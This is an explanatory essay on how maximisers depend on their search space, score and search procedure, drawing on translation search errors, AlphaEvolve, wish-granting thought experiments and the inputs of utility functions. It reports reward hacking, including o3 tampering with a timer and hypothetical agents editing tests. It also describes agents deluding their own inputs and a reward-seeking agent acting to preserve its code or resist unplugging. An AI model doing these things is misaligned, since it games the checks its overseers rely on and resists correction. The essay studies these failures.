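# Specifying what a maximiser searches and scores, and the danger of searching every possible input

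## What must be specified before a maximiser can run?

A maximiser is a process that takes a set of candidates and a rule for scoring them, and returns the highest-scoring candidate it can find. Examples include route planners, the part of a translation system that picks the final sentence, and software that screens millions of molecules for one that binds to a protein. Economists and AI researchers also model a rational agent as a maximiser that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. AI safety researchers worry that a powerful enough search might return something that scores extremely well but that nobody wants. How far this worry applies to a given system depends on details that discussions tend to skip, starting with which candidates the search is allowed to return.

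Before a maximiser can run, someone must specify a search space, a score and a search procedure. The search space, X, is the set of all candidates the maximiser may return. A candidate, x, is one possible output, such as a route, a text, a program or a plan. The score, U: X → ℝ, assigns each candidate a real number. Textbooks also call it the objective or, for agents, the utility function. The search procedure is the method for finding and comparing candidates. X and U together determine the right answer, and the procedure determines whether the maximiser finds it.

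The mathematical name for the right answer is argmax, short for "argument of the maximum":

argmax U = { x in X : U(x) ≥ U(y) for every y in X }

The maximum is the highest score, and the argmax is the set of candidates with that score, since several can tie. Many textbooks describe the problem as minimising a loss instead, but multiplying the score or loss by −1 turns either problem into the other.

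For a small X, a short loop does the whole job:

```
winner = nothing
record = minus infinity
for each x in X:
    if U(x) > record:
        winner = x
        record = U(x)
return winner
```

### Three routes, then a fourth

Suppose a driver's route planner has three routes in its search space, and the score is minus the travel time in minutes.

| Route | Minutes | U |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | −42 |
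| B | 38 | −38 |
| C | 35 | −35 |

The loop starts with A, since −42 is higher than the initial value of minus infinity. It replaces A with B, then B with C, and returns C when no candidates remain. A map update then adds route D to X. D takes 20 minutes because it cuts through a pedestrian street, so it scores −20 and wins. The scoring function hasn't changed, and D is the best candidate under it.

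Explaining what went wrong requires another quantity, the intended value V, which is how good a candidate is by the standards of the people using the maximiser, whether or not anyone has written those standards down. The driver wants to arrive soon without running anyone over. U and V rank A, B and C in the same order, so nobody has reason to notice that U leaves something out. The letters come from the article *Goodhart's Curse*, which uses U for a proxy measure and V for what humans truly value. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse".

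Enlarging X can never lower the best U. The old winner is still in the larger set, so a new winner has to match it or beat it. Nothing of the kind holds for V, and the V of the winner can rise, stay put or collapse. (How often it collapses depends on the statistics of picking a winner by an imperfect score.)

Engineers sometimes enlarge the search space on purpose. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a standard method for problems where each variable must be 0 or 1, such as whether to send a given truck. These problems are hard in general, so the engineer lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1. The larger space contains the original one, so its best score is a bound on the best score of the original problem. The solution with that score may call for sending 0.6 of a truck, in which case the engineer has to round it to 0 or 1.

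The driver can keep D from winning either by removing it from X or by leaving it in and lowering its score. The penalty must be more than fifteen minutes; a ten-minute penalty puts D at −30, which still wins. Neither repair deals with a route E across a farmer's field, if the map has one and nobody has thought of it.

### When there is no maximum, or more than one

A maximum may not exist. If X is every number from zero upwards and U(x) = x, there is always a larger number with a higher score. The lecture notes *Convex Sets* treat an unbounded problem like this as a modelling error, a sign that the constraints are too loose. Scores can also have an upper limit that no candidate reaches. Over the positive numbers, for example, −1/x gets closer to 0 as x grows but never reaches it. The constraints may also leave X empty, as when the driver demands a route under 30 minutes that avoids the pedestrian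 street.

Ties cause less mathematical trouble. Between −4π and 4π, the function −cos(x) reaches its maximum of 1 at four points, and any of them is a valid answer. But candidates that tie on U can differ a great deal on V. The loop above keeps the first one it reaches, so the order of the list determines which tied candidate is chosen.

Software has to return something in all these cases. *ArgMax*, a function in the Wolfram Language, returns one winner when several tie and "Indeterminate" when no candidate meets the constraints. When candidates approach the maximum but none reaches it, *ArgMax* returns the closest point it can specify, which may not belong to X. For example, when asked for the point farthest from (2, 3/2) inside a circle, excluding the circle itself, it may return a point on the circle.

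If X is finite and non-empty, U has a maximum on it. For infinite sets of points in ordinary space, the usual guarantee is the Weierstrass theorem, which says that a maximum exists if U is continuous and X is non-empty, bounded and closed, where "closed" means that X includes its own edge. Without these conditions on X, scores could keep rising as candidates moved towards infinity or towards an edge point that X leaves out. Most of the spaces that matter for AI are finite, since a text or program of limited length can take only so many forms, so a maximum exists and the difficulty is the size of the space.

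### How large search spaces get

If X is the set of all 100-character texts made from 26 letters and a space, it has 27^100 members, or about 10^143. A machine that had checked a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35 by now. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) make the same point about machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. With a common vocabulary size of 32,000 word pieces, the possible translations of up to 20 pieces outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

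Nearly all of the 10^143 texts of 100 characters are gibberish, but the rest include every true sentence, every threat and every plausible lie of that length. The description "any text of 100 characters" is only five words long, yet whoever uses it to specify X includes all of these texts without having looked at them.

### Why the search procedure shapes the result

No procedure can compare so many candidates one by one, so practical methods search a small part of X and use structure in the problem to choose which part. The simplest method is hill climbing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the problem of finding a graph, or network of points connected by edges, that has 50 points and as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The method starts from a random graph, adds or removes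 one edge at a time, keeps each change that improves the score, and stops when no small change helps.

A local search stops at a local maximum, a candidate that scores higher than its neighbours. For convex problems, roughly those where X has no dents and the score has a single hill, Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that a local maximum is also the global one. For other problems, the result can depend on the starting point. Wolfram's local search function, run on one polynomial from the starting points 1 and 50, finds two different peaks. *Maximising a function*, a teaching page on AI search, points out that if the best candidate is a single isolated spike, the odds of hitting it by sampling go to zero. A candidate can therefore be in X and have the highest score on U without any real search returning it.

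Stahlberg and Byrne give the clearest measurement of how much this matters. They ran an English–German translation model on 2,169 test sentences, with the log-probability that the model assigns to a translation as U, and varied only the search method. Greedy search takes the most likely next word piece at each step. Beam search keeps a few of the best partial translations, here ten, and extends them from left to right. The third method, exact search, relies on the fact that adding a word piece can only lower a translation's probability. It can therefore drop any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far and still find the true argmax. They graded the outputs with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation and is a rough stand-in for V.

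| Search procedure | BLEU | Missed the top-scoring translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty. Working translation systems had depended on their search failing to find it. Moving from greedy search to a beam of ten improved the translations slightly, but searching every possible output made them much worse.

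The problem persisted in larger models. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model that is small by current standards, and found that its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts. The figure fell to 16% and 7.7% in two versions trained further on full answers. They also showed that a perfectly trained model can have the same defect. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples is split evenly among ten bad texts. Each good abstract has probability (1 − ε)/2^100 and each bad text has probability ε/10, so the bad texts become the most probable outputs once ε passes about 7.9 × 10^−30. If one training example in a trillion is bad, exact search would return a bad text every time, while sampling would produce one about once in a trillion tries.

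Whether changing X helped depended on the change. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, the top-scoring translations clustered just above the new limit. When they fixed the length to that of the beam search result, exact search did as well as beam search. Yoshida and colleagues likewise found that the top-scoring outputs of a given length were nearly always fluent, as long as a sentence could fit in that length. They only tested outputs of up to 12 word pieces because the search required so much computation.

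Current language models mostly generate text by sampling, and a maximiser often then chooses among the samples. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers, a second model (the reward model) scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the method as widely used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, writes it as an argmax over the N samples. So X is nominally every possible text, but the system compares perhaps a few dozen that the first model was likely to generate. Raising N widens the search without changing X or U.

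### Writing the specification in practice

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches over computer programs, requires its users to supply these parts explicitly. Bérczi (2026) explains in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* that the user writes a fixed program that scores each candidate, marks the region of code that the system may change, and writes a prompt from which a language model proposes edits. The scoring program is U, the editable region determines X, and the prompt belongs to the search procedure. Bérczi wanted a function that falls, perhaps after a delay, as a geometric procedure runs, because such a function could show that the procedure ends. In the first few runs, the system found functions that read off a count of the objects created so far, in effect a clock. These functions scored well but explained nothing about the geometry.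 Bérczi excluded them by restricting the inputs that a candidate function could use, which changed X.

The user also has to decide what kind of thing a candidate is. For the graph puzzle, X could contain graphs or programs that build graphs. Georgiev and colleagues prefer programs, partly because many elegant graphs have short descriptions in code, while the many mediocre ones on which hill climbing gets stuck often do not. In the mode they used most, each program searches for a good object for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best one it finds. *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of geometry problems about sets of points, includes methods of both kinds. One learns to generate the points directly. Another evolves programs that construct or repair point sets, and each program may return at most 32 candidates per evaluation. The two methods have the same mathematical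 target, but they search different spaces, and different candidates are easy to find in each.

Users sometimes rewrite U to make the search easier. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them wanted to do a job with as few hyperplanes (flat slices through a space) as possible. Counting hyperplanes didn't show whether the search was getting closer to a solution, so the user asked about partial credit for near misses, while warning that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case." The AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for whatever the slices missed. This changed U so that the search could measure its progress, but the user's aim, V, stayed the same.

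Bäuerle and colleagues conclude that people typically cannot state their objective fully before they start, and work out what they meant by seeing which results score highest. Their evidence is interviews and logs from a small group, and they built the interface they were studying. Bérczi, a user with early access and help from the same team, similarly reports that the most time-consuming part of the project was revising the test cases, inputs, penalties and stopping rules until they matched the mathematical goal.

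## How does the word "function" bring in human purposes?

In everyday English, the function of a thing is what it is for. A smoke alarm's function is to warn people of a fire. In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns one output to each member of a stated set of inputs, called its domain. The rule doesn't need a purpose. A table that pairs each of a thousand molecules with a random number is a function, and a maximiser can search it and return the molecule with the highest number.

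Mathematicians usually treat a function as just its pairs of inputs and outputs. Two programs that give the same output for every input compute the same function, even if one programmer was looking for medicines and the other for poisons. People reintroduce purpose when they call a function a "utility function" or an "objective function", since "utility" suggests usefulness and "objective" suggests an aim. Someone who hears that a system has the objective of curing cancer may picture it trying to cure cancer, when it only has a rule that assigns numbers to candidates.

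*Genies and Wishes in the Context of Computer Science* appeared in August 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. Its opening part, *Using computers to find a cure*, deliberately avoids the word "function". In the comments, the author explained that everyone on the forum talked about utility functions but "no one is ever clear what it is a function of", and that people sometimes seemed to be relying on the everyday sense of the word. The author then asked one commenter to state the domain of any function that came up. Without a domain, the author would assume the word was there only to trigger an innate human notion of purpose.

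### Turning "cure cancer" into a score

In the post's example, someone with a powerful optimisation algorithm types "cure cancer" at a command line. The computer replies that there is no command "cure" and suggests "cube" or "curl". The algorithm has no goal, or even a domain on which anyone could define one.

The user has to supply both. The first step is to build a model of the biochemistry of healthy and cancerous human cells, which will be crude because a cell is complicated and computing power is limited. The user then decides what the search may vary, in this case the chemicals added to the model. These are the candidates, so X contains every chemical that the model can represent. Finally, the user writes a score. The post suggests something like this:

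U(x) = (fraction of cancer cells that x strongly disrupts) × (fraction of healthy cells that x does not strongly disrupt)

Some invented numbers show how it behaves.

| Candidate | Cancer cells disrupted | Healthy cells spared | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Cyanide | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Drug A | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Drug B | 95% | 80% | 0.76 |

Multiplying the fractions is sensible because a candidate that fails completely on either count scores 0. Adding them would give water and cyanide 1 point each out of a possible 2. But drug B scores highest, and it strongly disrupts a fifth of the patient's healthy cells, which would probably kill the patient.

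The score also counts every healthy cell equally. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, of which roughly 86 billion are neurons. If the model contained cells in those proportions, a chemical that destroyed every neuron but no other healthy cells would lose only 0.3% of its score. The word "strongly" is also a problem because a chemical that moderately damages every healthy cell counts as harmless.

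A more careful programmer could fix these problems by weighting the cells and grading the damage. Harm to anything outside the model is harder to account for, because no formula over the model's cells can refer to it. For example, doctors now use thalidomide to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but in the late 1950s and early 1960s it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it as a sedative. A model made up of adult cells contains no foetus, so it would give thalidomide the same score whether or not the drug harmed one. Similarly, a model without a liver would miss the harm from a chemical that the liver turns into a poison.

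The search space also contains no operations, vaccines or radiation treatments, so the search can't return one however well it would work. One commenter objected that the real difficulty with curing cancer is that researchers lack good hypotheses, and that an optimiser is useless until someone specifies the set to choose from. The search fails if that set is too narrow to include the cure or too wide for the search to find it. The author replied that chemistry is well understood, that researchers lack the computing power to work out its consequences in a cell, and that generating hypotheses is itself a kind of search. The commenter answered that human biochemistry was far from understood, and gave protein structure as an example.

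Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but that doesn't settle the argument. It learned from structures that biologists had already measured, so its success depended on their knowledge as well as a lot of computing power. The commenter does seem right that choosing X takes a good deal of insight, since whoever decides that the candidates are chemicals has already guessed what a cure will look like.

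In the comments, the author also argued that searches over formal models like this one are much less dangerous than stories about wishes suggest. That is a separate claim, and it depends partly on what people do with the highest-scoring input.

### What gives a thing its function

Philosophers have tried to define a thing's function, mostly with biology in mind. Larry Wright's 1973 paper *Functions* proposes that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because pumping explains why animals have hearts, and the noise doesn't.

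Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a part's function as what it contributes to some ability of a larger system that someone is trying to explain, regardless of how the part originated. Pumping is the heart's function in an account of how blood circulates. Its thumping could also count as a function in an account of how doctors diagnose heart disease with a stethoscope.

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) brings history back into the account of function. Roughly, a heart's "proper function" is whatever earlier hearts did that helped hearts get reproduced. This explains how a thing can have a function it can't perform. A malformed heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why it makes sense to call it malformed.

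The scoring formula in the cancer example has a function in all three of these senses. Its programmer wrote it to find a drug, which is roughly what Wright and Millikan mean by a function. On Cummins's account, its function within the search program is to rank candidates. So the formula can be for finding a cancer cure even if its top-scoring candidate is a poison, just as a malformed heart can be for pumping even if it fails to pump. The programmer's reasons explain why the formula exists, but the maximiser uses only the numbers the formula produces.

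### Labels that promise more than the code does

Programmers can mislead themselves in the same way when they name things. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, made fun of researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then assumed that the code did what the names suggested. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested renaming the procedure something like "G0034" to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood anything. He thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early AI program, had caused needless excitement because of its name, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been a better name.

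The cancer score can take the same test:

```
function cures_cancer(chemical):
    cells = simulate(chemical)
    return disrupted(cells.cancer) * spared(cells.healthy)
```

If the programmer changes "cures_cancer" to "G0034", the scores and the winner stay the same. A person reading the renamed code would have to read the third line to learn what it rewards, and might then ask about the liver.

One commenter on the 2013 post used a wishful label despite stating a domain. The author had asked what people would do with a very powerful optimiser. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often wrote on the forum, answered that the first step would be to build an accurate model of someone's mind. The domain would be the set of possible neural networks, and the score would measure how closely a network's behaviour matched a record of the person's behaviour, perhaps chat logs.

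The post's author replied that the winner would probably be a network with much of the recorded behaviour wired into it. Real brains are noisy, so even a perfect model of one wouldn't reproduce a particular record exactly, and a network built to store the record would score higher. "An accurate model of someone's mind" described V, whereas U measured agreement with some chat logs. Machine-learning engineers know this problem well and usually test a model on data kept out of its training.

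### A wish with no words in it

Stories about wishes usually blame the trouble on language: the genie takes the words too literally or twists them out of spite. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), removes language from the story altogether. The essay describes a fictional device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine and keeps resetting time until it gets a suitable outcome. The user assigns a reset probability to each possible outcome. If a coin toss has a 99% chance of a reset for heads and a 1% chance for tails, tails is 99 times as likely to survive, and the odds go from even to 99 to 1. In general:

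new probability of x ∝ ordinary probability of x × (1 − reset probability of x)

The user in the story is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. The device takes no English input, but it can scan its surroundings in 3D. So the user holds up a photograph of the mother to identify her, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The user shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" and presses Enter. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body high into the air.

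Some made-up numbers show how an ordinarily unlikely event can become the more likely one. Suppose a firefighter's rescue would move her 30 metres and is ordinarily a thousand times as likely as an explosion that would throw her 100 metres. If every extra ten metres makes an outcome ten times as likely to survive, the explosion's extra 70 metres multiply its chances relative to the rescue's by ten million, making it ten thousand times as likely as the rescue.

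U was a distance in metres, and the user's shout was never an input, so the device did not misunderstand the user. The shout had no effect on the result, just as the name "cures_cancer" has no effect on the cancer score.

Yudkowsky then considers some repairs. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also has a "Regret Button", and pressing it almost certainly triggers a reset. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach it, so the button doesn't trigger a reset.

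The 2013 post suggests making the device aim for a future in which the user presses a button marked "I am satisfied", which the user would do once the mother is safe. To keep the device from bringing about something wildly improbable, the user would also press the button if a die came up six on N rolls in a row. For N = 10, the chance of that is about 1 in 60 million, so the device would rarely get the button pressed through an event much less likely than that. This score is much better than distance because the user can look at the result before approving it. But it still rewards a button press, which can happen for the wrong reasons, so the post also proposes a password and medical monitors, in case a stroke makes the user's finger twitch.

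### Why people don't think of the explosion

Most people who hear the request would never think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky says the wish sounds so much safer than it is because people don't consider plans they would rate as terrible. A related essay, *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), explains how this leads to bad predictions. When people look for ways to reach a goal, they start with the options they like best and usually stop before they get to the ones they would hate. When they try to predict what another process will do, they run the same search in their heads and expect the process to arrive at the same answer.

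In Yudkowsky's main example, some early biologists believed that if evolution favoured groups that kept their populations small, animals would restrain their own breeding. When researchers later selected for small populations in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. Cannibals do well under that kind of selection because they keep the population down and still have offspring. According to Yudkowsky, the biologists had thought only of the solutions they would have used themselves.

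That is one historical episode, and the account of what the biologists were thinking is a guess, but psychologists have found something similar in experiments. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (2017), Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman asked people whether various actions were possible in a given situation. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral actions impossible than people who had time to reflect. This suggests that the tendency is real and that it weakens when people stop to think.

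This makes it hard to check a score by imagining what might win. The candidates that come to mind first mostly have a high V, and a designer who tries only those will find that U and V agree. A brute-force search goes through the list in order, whatever each candidate's V, so it reaches the explosion whenever that comes up. AI safety researchers use the term "unforeseen maximum" for a bad winner that nobody thought of. Designers can get some protection by looking for terrible candidates with high scores, or by asking people who think differently to look for them.

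Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He argues that nobody can predict which of their values they will need to judge the result. A rescuer should care about the mother's health and state of mind, and also, though less, about the family dog. His conclusion seems right for a device that can bring about almost any physically possible future, but much less convincing for a small search space. If the only options are the stairs, a ladder and waiting for the fire brigade, a crude score such as her chance of survival will probably be enough to pick a good one.

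### Does it help that AI models understand English?

The Outcome Pump takes no English input, but today's AI systems do. If someone asks a current language model to cure cancer, it is very unlikely to take this as a request to kill everyone with cancer. Doesn't that solve the problem?

The word "function" brings in human purposes, which counts against the picture of an AI as a literal-minded genie that *Using computers to find a cure* had already rejected in 2013. People tend to assume that a genie that does what it is told would be easier to build than one that does what they mean, because it would be a worse product. The author doubted that "told" and "meant" divide so neatly, and thought the distinction was mostly about plausible deniability. A commenter pointed out that nobody can follow a command without knowing what it means. A person who misunderstands an order hasn't done what they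 were told, even if they later claim they have. The author replied that misunderstanding an order can be in the listener's interest, and gave lawyers as an example.

This argument is persuasive for spoken requests. Even the most literal reading of a sentence takes a lot of context, and it would be odd for a system to use most of that context and ignore the part about not killing the patient. But the argument doesn't apply to code, because the rules of a programming language determine what a scoring formula computes, whatever its programmer intended. So for a maximiser there is a clear difference between what the programmer wrote, U, and what the programmer wanted, V.

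The author also argued that understanding a sentence means working out what led the speaker to say it. Someone who carelessly wishes for a cancer cure has never considered how the wish might lead to everyone's death, so that thought played no part in producing the sentence. A listener could therefore understand the speaker perfectly and still not know which side effects to avoid. The author thought that working those out was a separate and very difficult problem.

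In the cancer example, a language model asked to write the scoring function may well add terms for liver damage and birth defects that the user would have forgotten. But the search then scores chemicals using only that code. Facts about cancer that the code leaves out have no effect on which chemical scores highest, even if the model could have supplied them.

The more common case now is an AI agent, a language model that acts on a request by running programs or sending messages. Companies that build agents say they want them to follow the intention behind a request. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, asks them to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. That is a fairly good statement of V. But a model's behaviour comes from training, which is also a search. The candidates are settings of the model's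 internal numbers, and the score comes from sources such as automated tests and the ratings of human or AI graders. A model can learn what the Model Spec says even if that score did not select it for acting accordingly.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found a clear case of this in June 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes how o3, then one of OpenAI's newest models, cheated on some of METR's tasks. For instance, when asked to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the timer. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted behaviour like this, and it answered no every time, so it can't have misunderstood the request. More likely, training had rewarded high scores on such tasks, including some that the model got by cheating.

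Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* gives hypothetical examples in which an agent that has to make software pass its tests might edit the tests, and one with a backlog of insurance claims might deny them all. The article suggests that such an agent may have literally followed its instructions. The 2013 post gives a reason to doubt that. Among programmers, "make the software pass the tests" doesn't mean "edit the tests", and a contractor who did that would not have followed the instruction in any ordinary sense. Either way, the article's proposal to measure a "genie coefficient" is useful. The coefficient is how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant, which standard benchmarks can miss if they only record whether the agent completed the task.

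Yudkowsky has also had to separate what a machine understands from what it selects. In May 2024, he added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* because people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected machines to struggle to understand human values. He wrote that the essay is about how complex those values are, which matters for what it would take to get a superintelligence to want the right things, and not about what a superintelligence could predict or understand. The essay mostly supports him, since its central example is a machine that understands nothing and fails because of its score.

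Matthew Barnett made a subtler objection in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023). He accepted that understanding human values is different from being motivated by them. But he argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that anyone could query it. If so, a programmer can use the model's rating as the score instead of writing all of human morality into a formula, which would be a great improvement on a distance in metres. The maximiser would still return whichever candidate the model rates highest, even if that rating is wrong.

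## What is a utility function a function of?

A language model that rates candidates needs something to look at, and so does any other score. In the cancer example, the input was a chemical added to a simulated cell. Agents are more complicated because their candidates are plans, while the utilities usually belong to what a plan leads to. If u assigns a number to each possible result r, the agent scores a plan x by averaging over the results it expects:

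U(x) = sum over r of P(r | x) × u(r)

X is still the set of plans, but r could be several kinds of thing. Writers on AI use "utility function" for functions of at least four different inputs:

- variables in the agent's model of the world
- the agent's observations
- complete histories of its actions and observations
- states of the actual world

A designer can describe all four versions in the same words and get very different behaviour from them.

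### One room, four inputs

Suppose a machine has to keep a room at 20°C for a ten-hour night, and the room starts at 12°C. Its heater takes an hour to warm the room. The machine also has a thermometer on the wall and a lamp on a movable arm, which can warm the thermometer to 20°C in a minute. It keeps an estimate of the air temperature in its memory, which it can write to. Utility is the number of minutes, out of 600, for which the chosen input is 20°C.

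| Behaviour | Stored estimate | Readings | History (readings, but 0 if the lamp was ever on) | Air in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | 540 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Warm the thermometer | 0 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| Overwrite the estimate | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0 for the stored estimate in the lamp's row assumes that the machine's model includes what the lamp does. If the utility function scores only the thermometer's readings, the machine warms the thermometer with the lamp, because that is 59 minutes faster than using the heater. If it scores the stored estimate, overwriting the estimate is faster still.

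A utility over histories can penalise using the lamp because histories include actions. But the designer has to think of the lamp first, and may not think of opening the curtains so that the morning sun falls on the thermometer. Histories also leave out whatever the machine neither did nor observed. If someone leaves a mug of hot tea under the thermometer, a freezing night can produce the same history as a warm one, so both nights must get the same utility.

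The air temperature is closest to what the owner cares about, but a utility function of air temperature alone would score burning the furniture higher if that warmed the room faster. The machine also has no direct access to the air temperature, so it has to choose the plan that its model predicts will warm the air.

That suggests a better way to use the stored estimate. The machine can use its present model to forecast the air temperature under each plan, and score the plans by that temperature. It forecasts that overwriting the memory will leave the room at 12°C, so using the heater scores higher. Overwriting would score higher if utility counted the number that the memory will hold later. "A function of the model's variables" could mean either method of scoring.

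### Agents that control their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied a general form of the lamp problem. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box", a program that can change observations before they reach the agent. The agent supplies this program as part of its action.

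One of their agents receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and let r be the average reward it would earn by leaving the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), since honest work can't earn more than 1 even if there is no box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

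p > p × r + (1 − p), which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r)

The room machine's heater earns 540 out of 600, or 0.9, so the machine would switch to the lamp by the time it was about 91% sure that the lamp worked. If the heater earned only 0.5, being 67% sure would be enough.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations has the box produce the shortest string of observations that counts as success. An agent that gets utility for predicting its next observation has the box produce observations that are easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone, because it gains utility by ruling out possible environments and would learn little from the output of its own program.

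Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments" because they don't have full proofs. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. Real systems may never find an equivalent of the box, but some do. In METR's tests, for example, o3 tampered with the timer, which changed the measurement rather than the performance being measured.

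In a second set-up, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau looked at a simplified case in which the only alternative to the reward-seeking agent is a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing. In that case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, since losing the code would end the perfect rewards. Similarly, a machine with its lamp on the thermometer has a reason to stop the owner from unplugging it.

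### Scoring a learned model

Formally, it is easy to widen the utility function's domain from observations to histories. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a LessWrong post, describes a version of AIXI that replaces the sum of rewards with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. But someone still has to write a function that identifies warm rooms from such sequences.

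Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed doing this in two steps. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from the history h. In Hibbard's version, q is the program with the highest value of P(h | q) × P(q), where shorter programs have a higher prior probability P(q). The agent then computes utility from what the model implies about things it can't observe:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

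Here z is one possible history of the model's hidden variables, such as the air temperature. Suppose the thermometer reads 20 after an hour under the lamp. In a good model, the lamp accounts for the reading, and the chance that the air is at 20°C might be 1%, for a utility of 0.01. If the hour had been spent heating the air instead, the same reading might put that chance at 95%. Only the actions differ between the two cases, so Hibbard insists that the utility must depend on actions as well as observations.

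Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. While writing, he couldn't see or hear his dogs, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his model of the house, so a pleasant film about dogs would not have satisfied him.

Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), points out that because the model depends on the whole history, a utility based on the model does too. His proposal is therefore still a utility over histories, but one that uses each history to guess the state of the world and then scores that guess. This improves on banning the lamp, because a model that includes how thermometers work will discount readings raised by sunlight or a mug of tea without anyone having listed them.

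Hibbard supports the proposal with two simple examples but no general proof. He also describes an unavoidable difficulty, which is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. For chess, they can supply the model in advance. For the physical world, they can only supply specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and have the agent look for a matching structure in whatever model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. It could also find the wrong match. "The temperature of the air" and "the temperature of the patch of wall around the thermometer" may fit the designer's examples equally well, even though the lamp warms only the wall.

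The model may also be inaccurate. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. He reasonably treats this as a simpler and more basic failure than self-delusion, but it means the accuracy of the model limits how safe his agent can be.

### Being unsure which utility is right

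Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, kept histories as the input but made the agent uncertain about the utility function. His "value learner" has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is, given the history. It scores a plan like this:

U(x) = sum over h of P(h | x) × [sum over u of P(u | h) × u(h)]

Suppose the room machine assigns a 90% probability to the owner wanting warm air and 10% to the owner wanting only a thermometer reading of 20. Each utility now runs from 0 to 1, and the one for warm air uses the machine's estimate of the air temperature given the history. The heater satisfies both wishes for 540 of the 600 minutes, so it scores 0.9. The lamp satisfies only the wish for the reading and scores about 0.1. It would outscore the heater only if the machine assigned more than about 90% probability to the owner wanting only the reading.

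Most of the difficulty is now in specifying P(u | h), the rule for what counts as evidence about the owner's wishes. If the rule treats a note saying "I only care about the reading" as proof, the machine can write the note itself and then turn on the lamp. A good rule would give no weight to a note in the machine's own handwriting. So someone has to specify how evidence bears on values in enough detail to cover forgeries, which Dewey's formula doesn't do.

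### What happens when the variables vanish?

Both a learned model and a set of candidate utilities may refer to things that a better model no longer contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. The old utility function isn't defined for any state of the new model, so the agent can't rank its plans. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

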